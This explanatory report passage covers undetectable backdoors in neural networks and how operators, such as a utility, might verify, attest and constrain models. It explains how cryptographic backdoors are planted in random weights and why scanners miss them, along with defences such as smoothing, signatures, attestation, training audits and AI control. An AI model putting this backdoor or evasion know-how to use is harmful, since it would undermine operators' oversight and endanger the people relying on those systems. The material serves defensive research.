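Σᵢ wᵢ cos( 2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ) ),

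where the gᵢ are the random weights and the bᵢ are random shifts. A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, which depends on a secret vector k. For every i, the product gᵢ · k is very close to a half-integer such as 0.5 or 3.5. Adding k to the input then reverses the sign of every cosine. For example, if gᵢ · x + bᵢ is 0.1, the cosine is about 0.81, and if gᵢ · k is 3.5, adding k changes it to about −0.81. The whole sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

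To find the backdoor, an inspector who sees all the weights would have to notice that they line up with an unknown direction in a space of many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any feasible test able to do this would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and base new encryption methods on them. If the problems are hard, the backdoor is white-box undetectable, provided the trained network's answers are not too close to the borderline between yes and no. A similar result covers another network with one hidden layer of random weights, under a different assumption.

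The trainer in this attack runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A precedent from cryptography is Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator that was included in a US government standard and turned out to have a backdoor.

The attack doesn't seem to need specialised cryptographic software. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes building the white-box backdoor with two common numerical libraries. Statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models. However, the failure of a few tests to detect the backdoor can't establish that every feasible test would fail, and the implementation did not reproduce the lattice argument on which the guarantee of undetectability depends.

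The backdoor has two weaknesses for the attacker. Activating it always adds the same vector k, the key, to the input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can find the key by subtraction. The key may also give the attacker little advantage. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without it can efficiently find input changes that fool the network even more effectively, so such a network is unsafe even if its trainer was honest.

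### When the weights themselves look the same

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result for deep feedforward networks, in which data passes through many layers in one direction. The network must meet three conditions:

- The first layer combines n inputs into a smaller number m of outputs, using random bell-curve weights that training never changes.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between their inputs too much.
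- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness values in a digital image.

Bogdanov and colleagues argue that these conditions are reasonable. Random compression is an established way to shrink data, and other researchers have limited magnification to make networks harder to fool. But many networks in use don't meet the conditions. A classifier with ten possible answers usually has to compress its data again in a later layer, which breaks the second condition. The proof that only the trainer can exploit the backdoor relies on that condition, though the proof that the backdoor is undetectable does not.

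Their measure of similarity is total variation distance. For two procedures that produce outcome x with probabilities P(x) and Q(x), it is

D(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ | P(x) − Q(x) |.

Suppose a weight is positive 50% of the time after honest training and 53% of the time after dishonest training, and is otherwise negative. The probabilities of a positive and a negative sign each differ by 0.03, so the distance is ½(0.03 + 0.03) = 0.03. No test based only on this weight's sign can have an advantage above 0.03, however much computing power it uses. If the two procedures were equally likely beforehand, the best guess would be right 51.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

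The theorem applies this measure to the complete description of the network. The distance between honest and backdoored networks is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With a million inputs compressed to 100 outputs, that is about 0.01. Neither faster computers nor a breakthrough against lattice cryptography would get an inspector past this limit. But 0.01 is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a quick test that gains roughly this advantage by summing the squares of the first layer's weights. The test would be almost useless to a buyer with one model, but an investigator with about 10,000 models from the same trainer, each with its own backdoor, might detect the difference.

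The trainer's secret is a list z of +1s and −1s, one for each value in the input. Adding z to any input x changes every value but leaves the output almost the same. This is the reverse of the loan example, where a small change produced a different answer. The trainer can use z to make an altered input pass for the original, but not to choose the output. If a plant's model summarised its sensor readings and compared the summary with summaries from normal days, the trainer could add z to normal readings and the summary would still look normal. However, z is random, so the altered readings might not correspond to any dangerous condition, or even to a physically possible one.

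Bogdanov and colleagues define the backdoor's strength as the smallest difference in output that anyone without the key can feasibly find between two distinct inputs, divided by the largest difference that remains when the trainer uses the key. If these differences were 0.1 and 0.0001, the strength would be 1,000. They prove that this strength grows roughly as 2 to the power n/m, reduced by factors that depend on the network's size and later layers. This part of the theorem assumes that lattice problems are hard, but the limit on detection does not.

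They also trained a small network on images of clothing, compressing 784 pixels to 256 values. A classifier using the network's output was correct about 89% of the time. Altering an image with the key changed the output much less than replacing it with another picture of the same kind of garment. But √(256/784) is about 0.57, so the theorem offers little assurance that this backdoor is hard to detect. Bogdanov and colleagues left the exact distance for later work.

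In separate tests on a single layer with 100 inputs, the planted pattern produced an output over 100 million times smaller than the smallest that three search methods could find. The statistical theorem doesn't cover backdoors this strong. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that feasible tests would still miss them, but haven't proved it.

A developer could also use the same technique honestly, by planting a pattern and later revealing it to prove who trained the model. A hidden pattern is therefore not in itself evidence of sabotage.

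### From the theorems to a working plant

| Backdoor | Models covered | Tests that fail | What the key allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker | Any model whose input has room for a signature | Feasible tests that see only outputs | Choosing the answer by altering part of the input |
| Random Fourier features | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Feasible tests that see everything | Reversing a yes-or-no answer with a small change |
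| Compressing first layer | Deep feedforward networks that meet the three conditions | All tests, apart from a small advantage | Altering an input while keeping the output almost the same |

None of these gives a white-box guarantee for a modern language model, where training adjusts weights throughout the network. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) have since obtained a result for pre-trained image classifiers, which Bogdanov and colleagues say holds against feasible tests. Eggen and colleagues also have a design for modern classifiers, which Bogdanov and colleagues say resisted several defences in experiments.

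Eggen and colleagues describe earlier work that backdoored language models by building cryptographic functions into the weights. No feasible search can find an input that activates such a backdoor, even with full access to the model, so the trigger reconstruction that practical scanners use would fail. The method is not fully white-box undetectable, however, so an inspector who examines the weights might still notice the unusual structure.

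Another approach relies on obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it still works but nobody can understand how. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this approach far from practical. They add that even the honest models would have to contain obfuscated programs, which ordinary models don't.

The theorems also assume that the trainer is dishonest or that someone has tampered with the trainer's software. An outsider who publishes 250 poisoned web pages controls neither the network's structure nor its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoned data would probably fail to produce a white-box undetectable backdoor, because statistical methods can often detect traces of the poisoning. An intruder who compromised a software package that supplies random numbers would be a more realistic threat, though nobody is known to have attacked a model this way.

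The attacker must then deliver the altered input intact, which could be difficult in a plant where equipment rounds and filters sensor readings. If each bit of a 256-bit signature had an independent 1% chance of being wrong on arrival, the whole signature would survive only about 8% of the time (0.99²⁵⁶). Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can make the backdoor less fragile. A small model with a few dozen inputs may also have little room for a signature or a long secret pattern, and the theorems' security guarantees hold only as these lengths grow.

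Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions. This is true of a test meant to catch every possible backdoor, but it doesn't mean that every actual backdoor will escape detection. An attacker may lack the skill to use the paper's methods, may want a behaviour they don't cover, or may expect nobody to look. Practical scanners have found many simple backdoors, and the theorems don't make those harder to find.

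The theorems do make a clean scan less reassuring. In the earlier example of a supplier with an intruder, a clean scan cut the chance of a backdoor from 10% to 1.3%. If a quarter of such intruders used a backdoor that no scanner could detect (an invented share), the scanner would catch only 66% of backdoors instead of 88%, and the chance after a clean scan would be about 3.7%. Even if the scanner caught every detectable backdoor, the chance would still be about 2.7%.

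### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An operator who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to stop it from working. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse smoothing, which runs the model on many slightly randomised copies of an input and averages the answers. A backdoor that depends on a small, precise change to the input then has little effect, because the noise overwhelms that change.

For outputs between −1 and 1, the smoothed model h̃ satisfies

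| h̃(x) − h̃(x′) | ≤ (3.84/σ) × (distance between x and x′),

where σ is the size of the noise. If the attacker moves the input by a distance of 1 and σ is 40, the output can move by at most about 0.1. This holds for any model, however maliciously its trainer designed it.

Smoothing makes the model less accurate. Under certain conditions on the data, the average error rises by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of inputs and L measures how quickly the right answer changes with the inputs. With 100 inputs, σ = 40 and L = 0.0001, the increase is at most 0.08. If L is 0.001, the limit is 0.8, which is almost no guarantee on a scale from −1 to 1. No value of L is suitable for an alarm that should change from routine to urgent at exactly four metres, because the right answer jumps there. The operator could still measure the smoothed model's accuracy on clean cases and find it acceptable.

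Smoothing also takes more computing. By the standard bound that Goldwasser and colleagues use, about 1,000 runs are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 nearly 99% of the time. That is little computing for a small forecasting model but a lot for a large language model. More seriously, the operator must know roughly how large the attacker's change will be. An attacker who knows σ can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and adding enough noise to stop those may make the model useless. Smoothing stops similar inputs from giving different outputs, so it doesn't address the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, which makes different inputs give similar outputs.

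*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) presents another approach, inspired by a technique for computing an answer from the answers to random questions. For example, a model might compute a function f that multiplies its input by a fixed number. To find f(7) without asking for it, a user can pick a random number such as 12, ask the model for f(19) and f(12), and subtract. If f multiplies by 3, the result is 57 − 36 = 21, the correct value of f(7). Each question looks random on its own, so planting a wrong answer at 7 doesn't help an attacker.

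Global mitigation, one version of the defence, removes all backdoors from a model. It works if the true answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function (roughly, one that a few wave-like patterns can describe). Local mitigation takes less computation and corrects the model's answer for each input of interest with high probability. Both need only the model's inputs and outputs, so a company that rents a model could use them. But both rely on the right answers having a known mathematical regularity. Some physical quantities may have such a regularity, but the right reply to a maintenance question almost certainly doesn't.

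### When defence is possible at all

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies the limits of defence more generally. It assumes the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, and compares defence with learning, which means recovering a function from examples.

If computing power is unlimited, defence is exactly as hard as learning. Roughly, learning makes defence possible because a defender who can learn the function can build a fresh copy from random examples and compare its answers with the suspect model's. The examples would almost never include the trigger, so the copy would lack the backdoor. With realistic limits on computing, defence is strictly easier than learning, so a defender can sometimes protect a model that they could not have trained. But defence becomes impossible for kinds of functions rich enough to include obfuscated programs.

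This suggests that simple models are easier to defend than complex ones. Large neural networks can in principle represent any fixed logical circuit, which puts them closer to the case where defence is impossible. This describes what an attacker could build, but not most real attacks, because current obfuscation methods are too inefficient. The assumption of a random trigger favours the defender, since a real attacker can choose a trigger that suits the model.

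### Checking the training instead of the model

A buyer could ask the trainer for a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that their white-box attack passes such a check unless the proof also covers the random numbers used in training. The buyer could supply those numbers, the trainer could prove that it drew them properly, or several parties could generate them together, which works if at least one is honest. The proof takes considerably more computing to produce than training does, and it helps much less when the buyer relies on the trainer to choose the algorithm and the data.

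If a network's first layer stays fixed during training, a check that takes much less work would stop the specific attacks described here. The buyer generates the random numbers for that layer, sends them to the trainer, and compares them with the first layer of the finished model. A match rules out a backdoor hidden in those numbers, but the trainer could still have planted a different one in the layers it trained.

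## Once a system is running, how can anyone confirm that it is the one that was checked?

An operator can confirm quite reliably that a file has not changed since someone approved it, and less reliably that a particular machine is running that file. Neither check shows that the file behaves as intended. If a water company approves an alarm model that already has a backdoor, any file that matches the approved one will have the same backdoor.

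| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The file is the approved file | Hashes, digital signatures, provenance records | The machine may be running some other file |
| The machine is running that file | Hardware attestation, comparing outputs with a reference copy | The approved file may have a backdoor |
| The file behaves as intended | Behavioural tests, scans, audits, evidence about the training | Triggers that nobody tried, or a backdoor that no practical test can detect |

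### Hashes and signatures

Hashes, the short fingerprints used in logs and lock files, also work for model files. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and with a common function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a feasible way to make a second file with the same hash. A utility can therefore record the hash when it approves a model, then recompute it later and compare the two. Someone could replace the file after a check, so the safest time to check is when the machine loads the model. Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to check models periodically while they are in service, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel.

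A hash doesn't show who approved the file, and an attacker who replaces a model on a website can also replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature addresses both problems. *Sentry* (2025) explains that with Sigstore, a free signing system, the signer signs the model's short hash, so even a very large model needs only a small signature. Sigstore uses short-lived keys tied to the signer's online identity and records each signature in a public log, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). A supplier that watches the log can spot signatures it didn't make. But an intruder who controls the release process gets a genuine signature, as happened in the second LiteLLM compromise.

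The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing, in which one signature covers the hashes of the files in a model's directory. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking those signatures on download is still a manual step, although Red Hat ships a tool that can do it before a service starts. A signature gives no protection unless someone checks it, so the weakness at present is more in how buyers check models than in how publishers sign them.

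Practice also varies on what to sign. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that participants at an industry meeting in September 2024 listed which files belong in a model's hash as an open question. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) found that publishers often sign the weights or the packaged program but leave out templates and settings, which people edit afterwards. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would have prevented the attack that paper describes. A system prompt is even easier to miss, because operators usually keep it outside the model's directory.

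### Provenance records and inventories

A provenance record describes how a file was made. The best-known framework for ordinary software is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), whose records identify the system that built the file and list the instructions, the settings and the hashes of every input. An inventory lists what a product contains. The CycloneDX inventory format has a version for machine learning that lists a model's components. If a component is found to be compromised, a utility with an inventory can look up whether it is affected instead of asking every supplier.

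Signatures and records are both statements by the producer. A signature on a false record proves only who made it, so a record is much more useful if someone else can repeat the work and get the same file. Much ordinary software can now be checked this way. Debian, a large free operating system, can rebuild more than 96% of its packages to exactly the same bytes, and an outsider can compare a rebuild with the published package. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) tested whether anyone can do the same for AI models.

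### The approved weights and the compressed file

Many users run a quantized copy of the model that the developer signed. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, which shrinks a model with 7 billion weights from 14 gigabytes to about 4. Often a third party makes the copy. The developer's signature doesn't cover it, and a signature from whoever made it shows where it came from but not that it is faithful to the original. To confirm that, a checker has to repeat the quantization on the signed weights and compare the hash of the result with that of the copy.

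Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of such files on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 were in scope. None recorded everything needed to repeat the compression. The source weights and calibration data were obtainable for up to 148 of them, but no file or description recorded the full software environment used for the compression. The researchers acknowledge that this result is partly due to the test's design, because the file format has no field for this information. A checker willing to guess the missing settings could still have reproduced at least three of the files.

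In a closer trial, they tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories with unusually good descriptions. The published information was enough to reproduce one. After they added two missing details (a compiler setting and a list of how precisely to store each part of the model), seven of the eight files came out identical on ordinary PC processors and five on ARM processors. Compression is sensitive to tiny rounding differences, which can lead the program to choose a different scale for a whole block of weights. One compiler setting removed the differences between the processors they tested, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they checked.

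Liu and Tsai tried accepting near matches instead and found that tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as ordinary rounding differences. That is about 3 million weights in their 1.5-billion-weight model. A carefully targeted change escaped the statistical test altogether, so they recommend accepting only exact matches.

An exact match does not prove that the compressed file is safe. An attacker can prepare the original weights so that harmful behaviour appears only after compression, even if the person compressing them does not tamper with them. Repeating the compression then reproduces the same harmful file.

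### Attestation by hardware

Attestation is evidence about what a machine is running. When the machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The operator compares the hash with the approved value. The signed statement must also include a fresh random number that the operator sent, so that nobody can replay an old statement. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this process for models that run on graphics processors (GPUs). The processor and the GPU each produce a signed report, and the GPU releases the keys for their encrypted link only after both reports pass. The model then runs in a protected area of memory that even the server's own operating system can't read or alter.

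The attestation covers the software that loaded at launch. Weights often load later as data, in which case the approved software has to hash them and refuse to run the wrong ones. The same is true of templates and system prompts. The launch hash also wouldn't change if an intruder exploited a flaw in the approved software after launch. An operator therefore has to know what a supplier's attestation covers before relying on it.

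Researchers have also defeated the hardware's protections. Two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, place a small device between a computer's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to current chips' memory encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text. Fixing this requires new hardware. TEE.fail could extract a key that Intel's attestation depends on, and someone with such a key may be able to produce valid attestations for a machine running any software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors.

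*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in guarded data centres are harder to tamper with physically. That helps protect a utility against outsiders, but much less against the company that runs the data centre. A server in an unstaffed substation is exposed to anyone who gets through the fence. Designs for attesting AI models commonly leave out physical attacks. *PAL*M* (2026), for instance, excludes them and trusts the Intel and NVIDIA hardware. Attestation is still worth having because it stops an ordinary intruder who has taken over the operating system from quietly swapping a model, but it is weak evidence that a state intelligence service or a dishonest host has not tampered with the system.

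### Comparing outputs with a reference copy

An operator can also check a running model by giving the same input to a trusted copy and comparing the outputs. The outputs often differ slightly even if the models are the same, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. If the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and the split can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling.

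In a language model, one such difference can change the choice of a word and, with it, the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through the same large model, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. Some serving systems can prevent this. *LLM-42* (2026) describes one that recomputes each stretch of text in a fixed order before releasing it. But a checker using different hardware may still get different numbers.

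Karvonen and colleagues therefore measure how far each token departs from what the reference copy would have chosen. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so both sides use the same random numbers. The reference copy reads the answer so far and gives every possible next token i a score

z(i) = ℓ(i) + T · g(i),

where ℓ(i) is the model's own preference for the token, g(i) is the shared random number and T sets how much randomness to allow. The copy would choose the token with the highest score. If the provider sent a different one, the checker records the gap

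δ = z(reference's token) − z(provider's token).

Suppose the provider's alarm model answered "routine", but the reference copy scores "urgent" at 7.2 and "routine" at 7.1. Rounding might explain that gap of 0.1, but a gap of 4 would need another explanation. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly, so the checker averages the gaps over many tokens.

With this method, Karvonen and colleagues could tell almost perfectly, from about 300 tokens, whether a provider had secretly compressed a model to 4 bits. A second method compares compressed summaries of the model's internal activity rather than its choice of tokens. It needed only two tokens of output, but the provider has to compute and send the summaries, and the method can't show that the provider picked the tokens properly. When honest providers could use any of several types of GPU, the standard version of the token comparison missed two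 small faults in one of the three models: slightly too much randomness, and a bug that occasionally picked between the two most likely tokens at random. It could detect both when the provider and the checker used the same equipment.

Such checks would have caught real problems. Karvonen and colleagues report that some companies' versions of the open model Kimi K2 matched a reference version only 61–72% of the time on a rough measure of tool use. Anthropic disclosed a bug in its own service that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and went unnoticed for weeks. These were faults rather than sabotage, and the experiments in *DiFR* didn't include a provider who swaps in a backdoored copy.

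A rare swap would be hard to catch by sampling. If the provider alters one answer in a million and the checker replays 1% of all answers, each altered answer has only a 1% chance of being replayed. Replaying answers also requires the model's weights, so a utility that rents a proprietary model can't do it alone. And if the approved model has a backdoor, the reference copy has it too, so both will give the same wrong answer to the trigger and the check will pass.

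Checking a model by rerunning its inputs is easier for the small models near pumps and breakers. A forecasting model produces only a few numbers, so a utility can rerun every input through the checked model on a second machine and compare the results, allowing for differences in the last decimal places. If someone has swapped the running model for a backdoored one, their outputs will differ as soon as the trigger arrives, even though nobody at the utility knows what the trigger is.

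A mathematical proof that the provider ran the right model would remove the need for a trusted copy. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 986 seconds to prepare and 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, the proof for a 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days.

### Why training is harder to verify

All of these checks compare a system with something already approved, which isn't possible during training. The weights change at every step and, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, no stable reference hash exists. An auditor who repeats the run and gets a different result can't tell whether someone cheated. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that two honest runs of the same procedure from different random starting points end in different, equally valid weights. Even with the same starting point, small rounding differences can accumulate into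 different weights and behaviour, according to *Hawkeye* (2026). Saving the complete state at every step would help, but it takes the enormous storage described earlier.

Short stretches of training are easier to repeat. An auditor who knows the starting state and the list of examples can repeat a few steps and get nearly the same weights. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) builds on this by proposing a training transcript, which contains the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved along the way. An auditor could then examine parts of the transcript instead of repeating the whole run.

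### Proofs of what data went in

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a cheaper test that could cover every stretch of training. They noticed that a model briefly becomes unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. For a piece of text d and saved weights W, they measure

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d.

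If the developer used d between two saved copies, M should jump from the first copy to the second. A developer who invented the transcript or skipped much of the declared data would not produce the expected pattern of jumps. Checking can add as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training.

The method is a poor defence against backdoors. Choi and colleagues say that any check that uses much less computation than training will almost certainly miss a change to only a few examples. If a developer trains on all the declared data plus 250 secret documents, the declared data still produces the expected jumps.

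*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system for detecting this kind of undeclared addition. As training runs, the system writes a chain of signed records. Each record contains compact fingerprints of the weights before a training step, the data used, and the weights afterwards, and the "after" fingerprint must match the "before" fingerprint of the next record. The system also repeats randomly chosen steps to check whether the declared data produces the declared change. A trainer who slips in an extra step breaks the chain, and one who uses undeclared data within a step may be caught if the system repeats that step.

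They tested the system on models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. In their large sharded tests, which repeated 1% of the steps, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory. When undeclared data was spread evenly through the run, the system almost always caught amounts large enough for known poisoning attacks. If 250 poisoned documents fall in 250 different steps, the chance of replaying at least one of those steps is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. If an attacker packs the documents into 25 steps, the chance drops to 22%. However, Souly and colleagues found that poison concentrated in a few batches works less well.

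The most doubtful assumption in the practical version of the system is that the trainer can't forge or modify the program that writes the records, even though the trainer controls the computer it runs on. Only deliberate scrambling of the program's code protects it, and a state agency might well defeat that. The security proofs assume a stronger cryptographic method, which Liu and Sharma replaced with scrambling for speed. Purely cryptographic proofs of training avoid this assumption, but according to *OVIG* (2026), they still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

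### A training run that anyone can replay

Developers can also make training exactly repeatable. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) did this in *OPEN-1B* for a language model with 1.61 billion weights at the company Gensyn. They fixed the order of every sum, the order of the data and the source of every random number, so that a laptop and a GPU cluster get the same result to the last bit. They also published the data, a hash for every step, and the full state at every hundredth step, which by calculation takes about 13 terabytes. Anyone can replay a step and compare hashes without having to allow for small numerical differences.

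The run used 400 billion tokens and took 27.8 days on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues report that exact repeatability takes about five times the computing time of ordinary software. That comparison leaves out hashing. With a hash at every step, their figures show it takes closer to 6.7 times as long. The model also scores below a similar one that another group trained on ten times as much data.

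Replaying the whole run would take about 1,300 days on a single H100, so the plan is for many volunteers to check a few steps each. If auditors eventually cover every step, they will find any undeclared data. This is much stronger than checking a random sample, but it requires enough volunteers and someone to track which steps remain unchecked. The largest commercial models are hundreds of times bigger or more, and their developers don't publish their data. A private auditor could replay those runs, but few developers would voluntarily accept the cost.

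Donaghy and colleagues claim that such an audit can detect backdoors planted with undisclosed data, which seems right, but the audit can't detect poison in the disclosed data. Open-1B learned mostly from web pages, and if 250 of them were poisoned before anyone collected them, every replay would still match. The audit proves that the training followed the declared procedure, but someone still has to judge whether the data was safe.

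### Tools that are themselves compromised

Every check so far relies on some other tool, such as a hashing program, a compiler or a chip, which may itself have been tampered with. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described this problem in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler translates readable source code into the instructions a computer runs. Thompson showed how to alter one so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source could have seen this alteration, so he added a second, which made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a clean copy of its own source. He could then delete both from the source, and any new compiler built from it with the altered compiler would still contain them, even though reading the source would not reveal them.

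The same problem could undermine the checks on AI models. If everyone who repeats a compression uses the same tampered compiler, their results will agree and all be wrong. Open-1B's training and replay both use Gensyn's proprietary arithmetic library, which makes the audit possible. There is no suggestion that anything is wrong with the library, but a hidden alteration in it would affect both sides equally, and the hashes would still match. Since the correct answer is exact, a second group could remove this dependence by writing its own library to the same arithmetic rules. An attacker would then have to compromise both libraries in the same way.

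The problem is even closer to Thompson's when models help to train other models. Banerjee and Aarne describe an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model with some trait writes text unrelated to that trait, and a second model trained on the text acquires the trait anyway. A person reading the text would find nothing wrong with it, and the same is true of Thompson's source code. The effect occurs only when both models derive from the same original, so Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record which model wrote each piece of artificial training data and to be most suspicious of text from the model they are training.

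An operator cannot completely escape this regress, because checking one tool requires another. A utility can still choose where to stop checking. Comparing hashes on two computers of different makes, with software from different sources, takes a few minutes and rules out all but a very well-prepared attacker.

### A utility's approved model, and three changes

Suppose a utility approves a language model that sorts alarms by urgency and explains its choices. The utility records hashes of the weights, template, settings and system prompt, and keeps a copy of each along with the model's answers to 5,000 test alarms. The supplier runs the model on servers with attestation that covers the weights and the software but not the prompt. The supplier first compresses the weights to save money, then rewrites the system prompt to make the explanations shorter, and finally ships an update whose weights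 have had further training. It signs everything it ships. Each column of the table compares the system after one of these changes with the version just before it, assuming that the utility had tested and approved that earlier version.

| Check | After compression | After the prompt change | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's signature | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Hash of the weights | Fails | Passes | Fails |
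| Hash of the whole release, including the prompt | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation against the approved value | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Outputs against the approved copy | Probably fails | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| Repeating the change from approved weights | Passes if the supplier recorded every setting | Not needed | Possible only if the further training is replayable |

The signature passes every time, so a utility that checks only the signature will miss all of the changes. The prompt change also passes the hash of the weights and the attestation. Even a reworded prompt deserves suspicion, because a malicious prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor, as Banerjee and Aarne point out. All the failures would look the same whether or not the supplier was honest, so a failed hash check means that the earlier approval no longer applies, not that someone has tampered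 with the model.

After the compression, the utility has to repeat its behavioural tests and any scan for backdoors, since a harmful behaviour may appear only in the compressed version. Someone also has to read every answer that changed, because overall accuracy doesn't show which kinds of errors the model makes. Suppose compression changes 40 of the 5,000 answers, correcting 20 and making 20 others wrong. Accuracy is unchanged, but the compressed model is more dangerous if the old errors were mostly false alarms and 15 of the new ones label an urgent alarm "routine".

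The prompt change requires less rechecking. The prompt is ordinary text, so an engineer can compare the new version with the old one line by line. The utility must rerun the behavioural tests with the new prompt, along with any scan that works by giving the model inputs. Any analysis of the weights alone still holds, because the weights have not changed.

The earlier checks do not apply to the updated model, so the utility should treat it as a new one. It can ask the supplier which data the further training used and who had access to it, though it will usually have to trust the answer. The old copy remains useful because running both versions on the same alarms shows where their behaviour differs. If the supplier had shipped all three changes in a single release, the utility could not have told which change caused which difference, so it is worth requiring separate releases in the contract.

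## What can an operator do when a model cannot be fully verified?

An operator can assume that the model may already be compromised and limit what it can do. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach AI control. It includes logging and reviewing the model's actions, giving it only narrow tasks, running it in an isolated environment and, if it writes out its reasoning, inspecting that reasoning before anything acts on the answer. They consider it the least developed of the defences they discuss. Engineers have long designed industrial plants on the assumption that parts will fail, however, so plant operators start with an advantage.

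### The December 2025 principles

The most specific official advice is the guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA and its partner agencies. It has four principles:

- **Understand AI.** Learn its particular risks, train staff, and agree with suppliers who is responsible for what.
- **Consider whether to use AI in the plant at all.** Compare it with established technology, protect operational data, and question suppliers.
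- **Establish governance and assurance.** Assign responsibility, test the system, and bring it under existing security rules.
- **Embed oversight and failsafe practices.** Monitor the system, keep people in charge, and plan for it to fail.

The agencies illustrate the second principle with a fictional company that wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%. The only risk they list is replacing equipment too early. A tampered model could do more harm by reporting a failing generator as healthy, so an operator who borrows the example should add that risk.

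The advice on suppliers is mostly about contracts. CISA wants operators to obtain a list of the product's software components, details of its AI features and the location where any model runs. The supplier should tell customers if it learns that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The operator should control how the supplier uses operational data, ask whether the product can work on site without a constant internet connection, and be able to switch AI features off. For a small utility with little bargaining power, the right to switch AI features off is probably the term most worth insisting on, because it helps even when the supplier doesn't know anyone has tampered with the model.

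The agencies prefer that the plant push selected data out to the AI system, so the system never needs a standing connection into the plant. When data must cross into business networks, they recommend one-way transfers through a staging area that the operator audits.

They also say that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning physical safety in the plant. They would limit active control by AI unless a person can intervene, and they want staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading, a vibration sensor or their own senses. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because the models can produce plausible falsehoods. A possible hidden backdoor is another reason to follow that rule.

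Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. CISA advises operators to decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before they switch, and to explain in their emergency plans how to bypass or replace the AI.

The agencies advise operators to keep refining models with new operational data, which helps the models stay accurate as a plant changes. But each round of training is another opportunity for poisoning, so an operator could retrain on a fixed schedule and test each retrained model as if it were new.

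The agencies state that any action under the guidance is voluntary, but an operator can make much of the advice binding on a supplier by putting it in the contract. The agencies also note that current AI standards mostly suit office systems, and that AI may not meet the safety standards for industrial equipment.

### Zero trust in a plant

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US government bodies, covers industrial systems in general. Zero trust means that no user, device or program gets access just because it is inside the network. Operators who follow this approach assume that an intruder has already got in and try to limit what the intruder can reach. This is also a sensible way to treat a model that might have a backdoor. The guide's recommendations are mainly for US government organisations, but any operator can use them.

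The agencies warn against copying zero trust from office networks without adapting it. A security scan can knock an old controller offline, and a strict login rule could lock out an operator during an emergency. The agencies therefore call for short-lived, strictly audited emergency accounts that override the normal restrictions.

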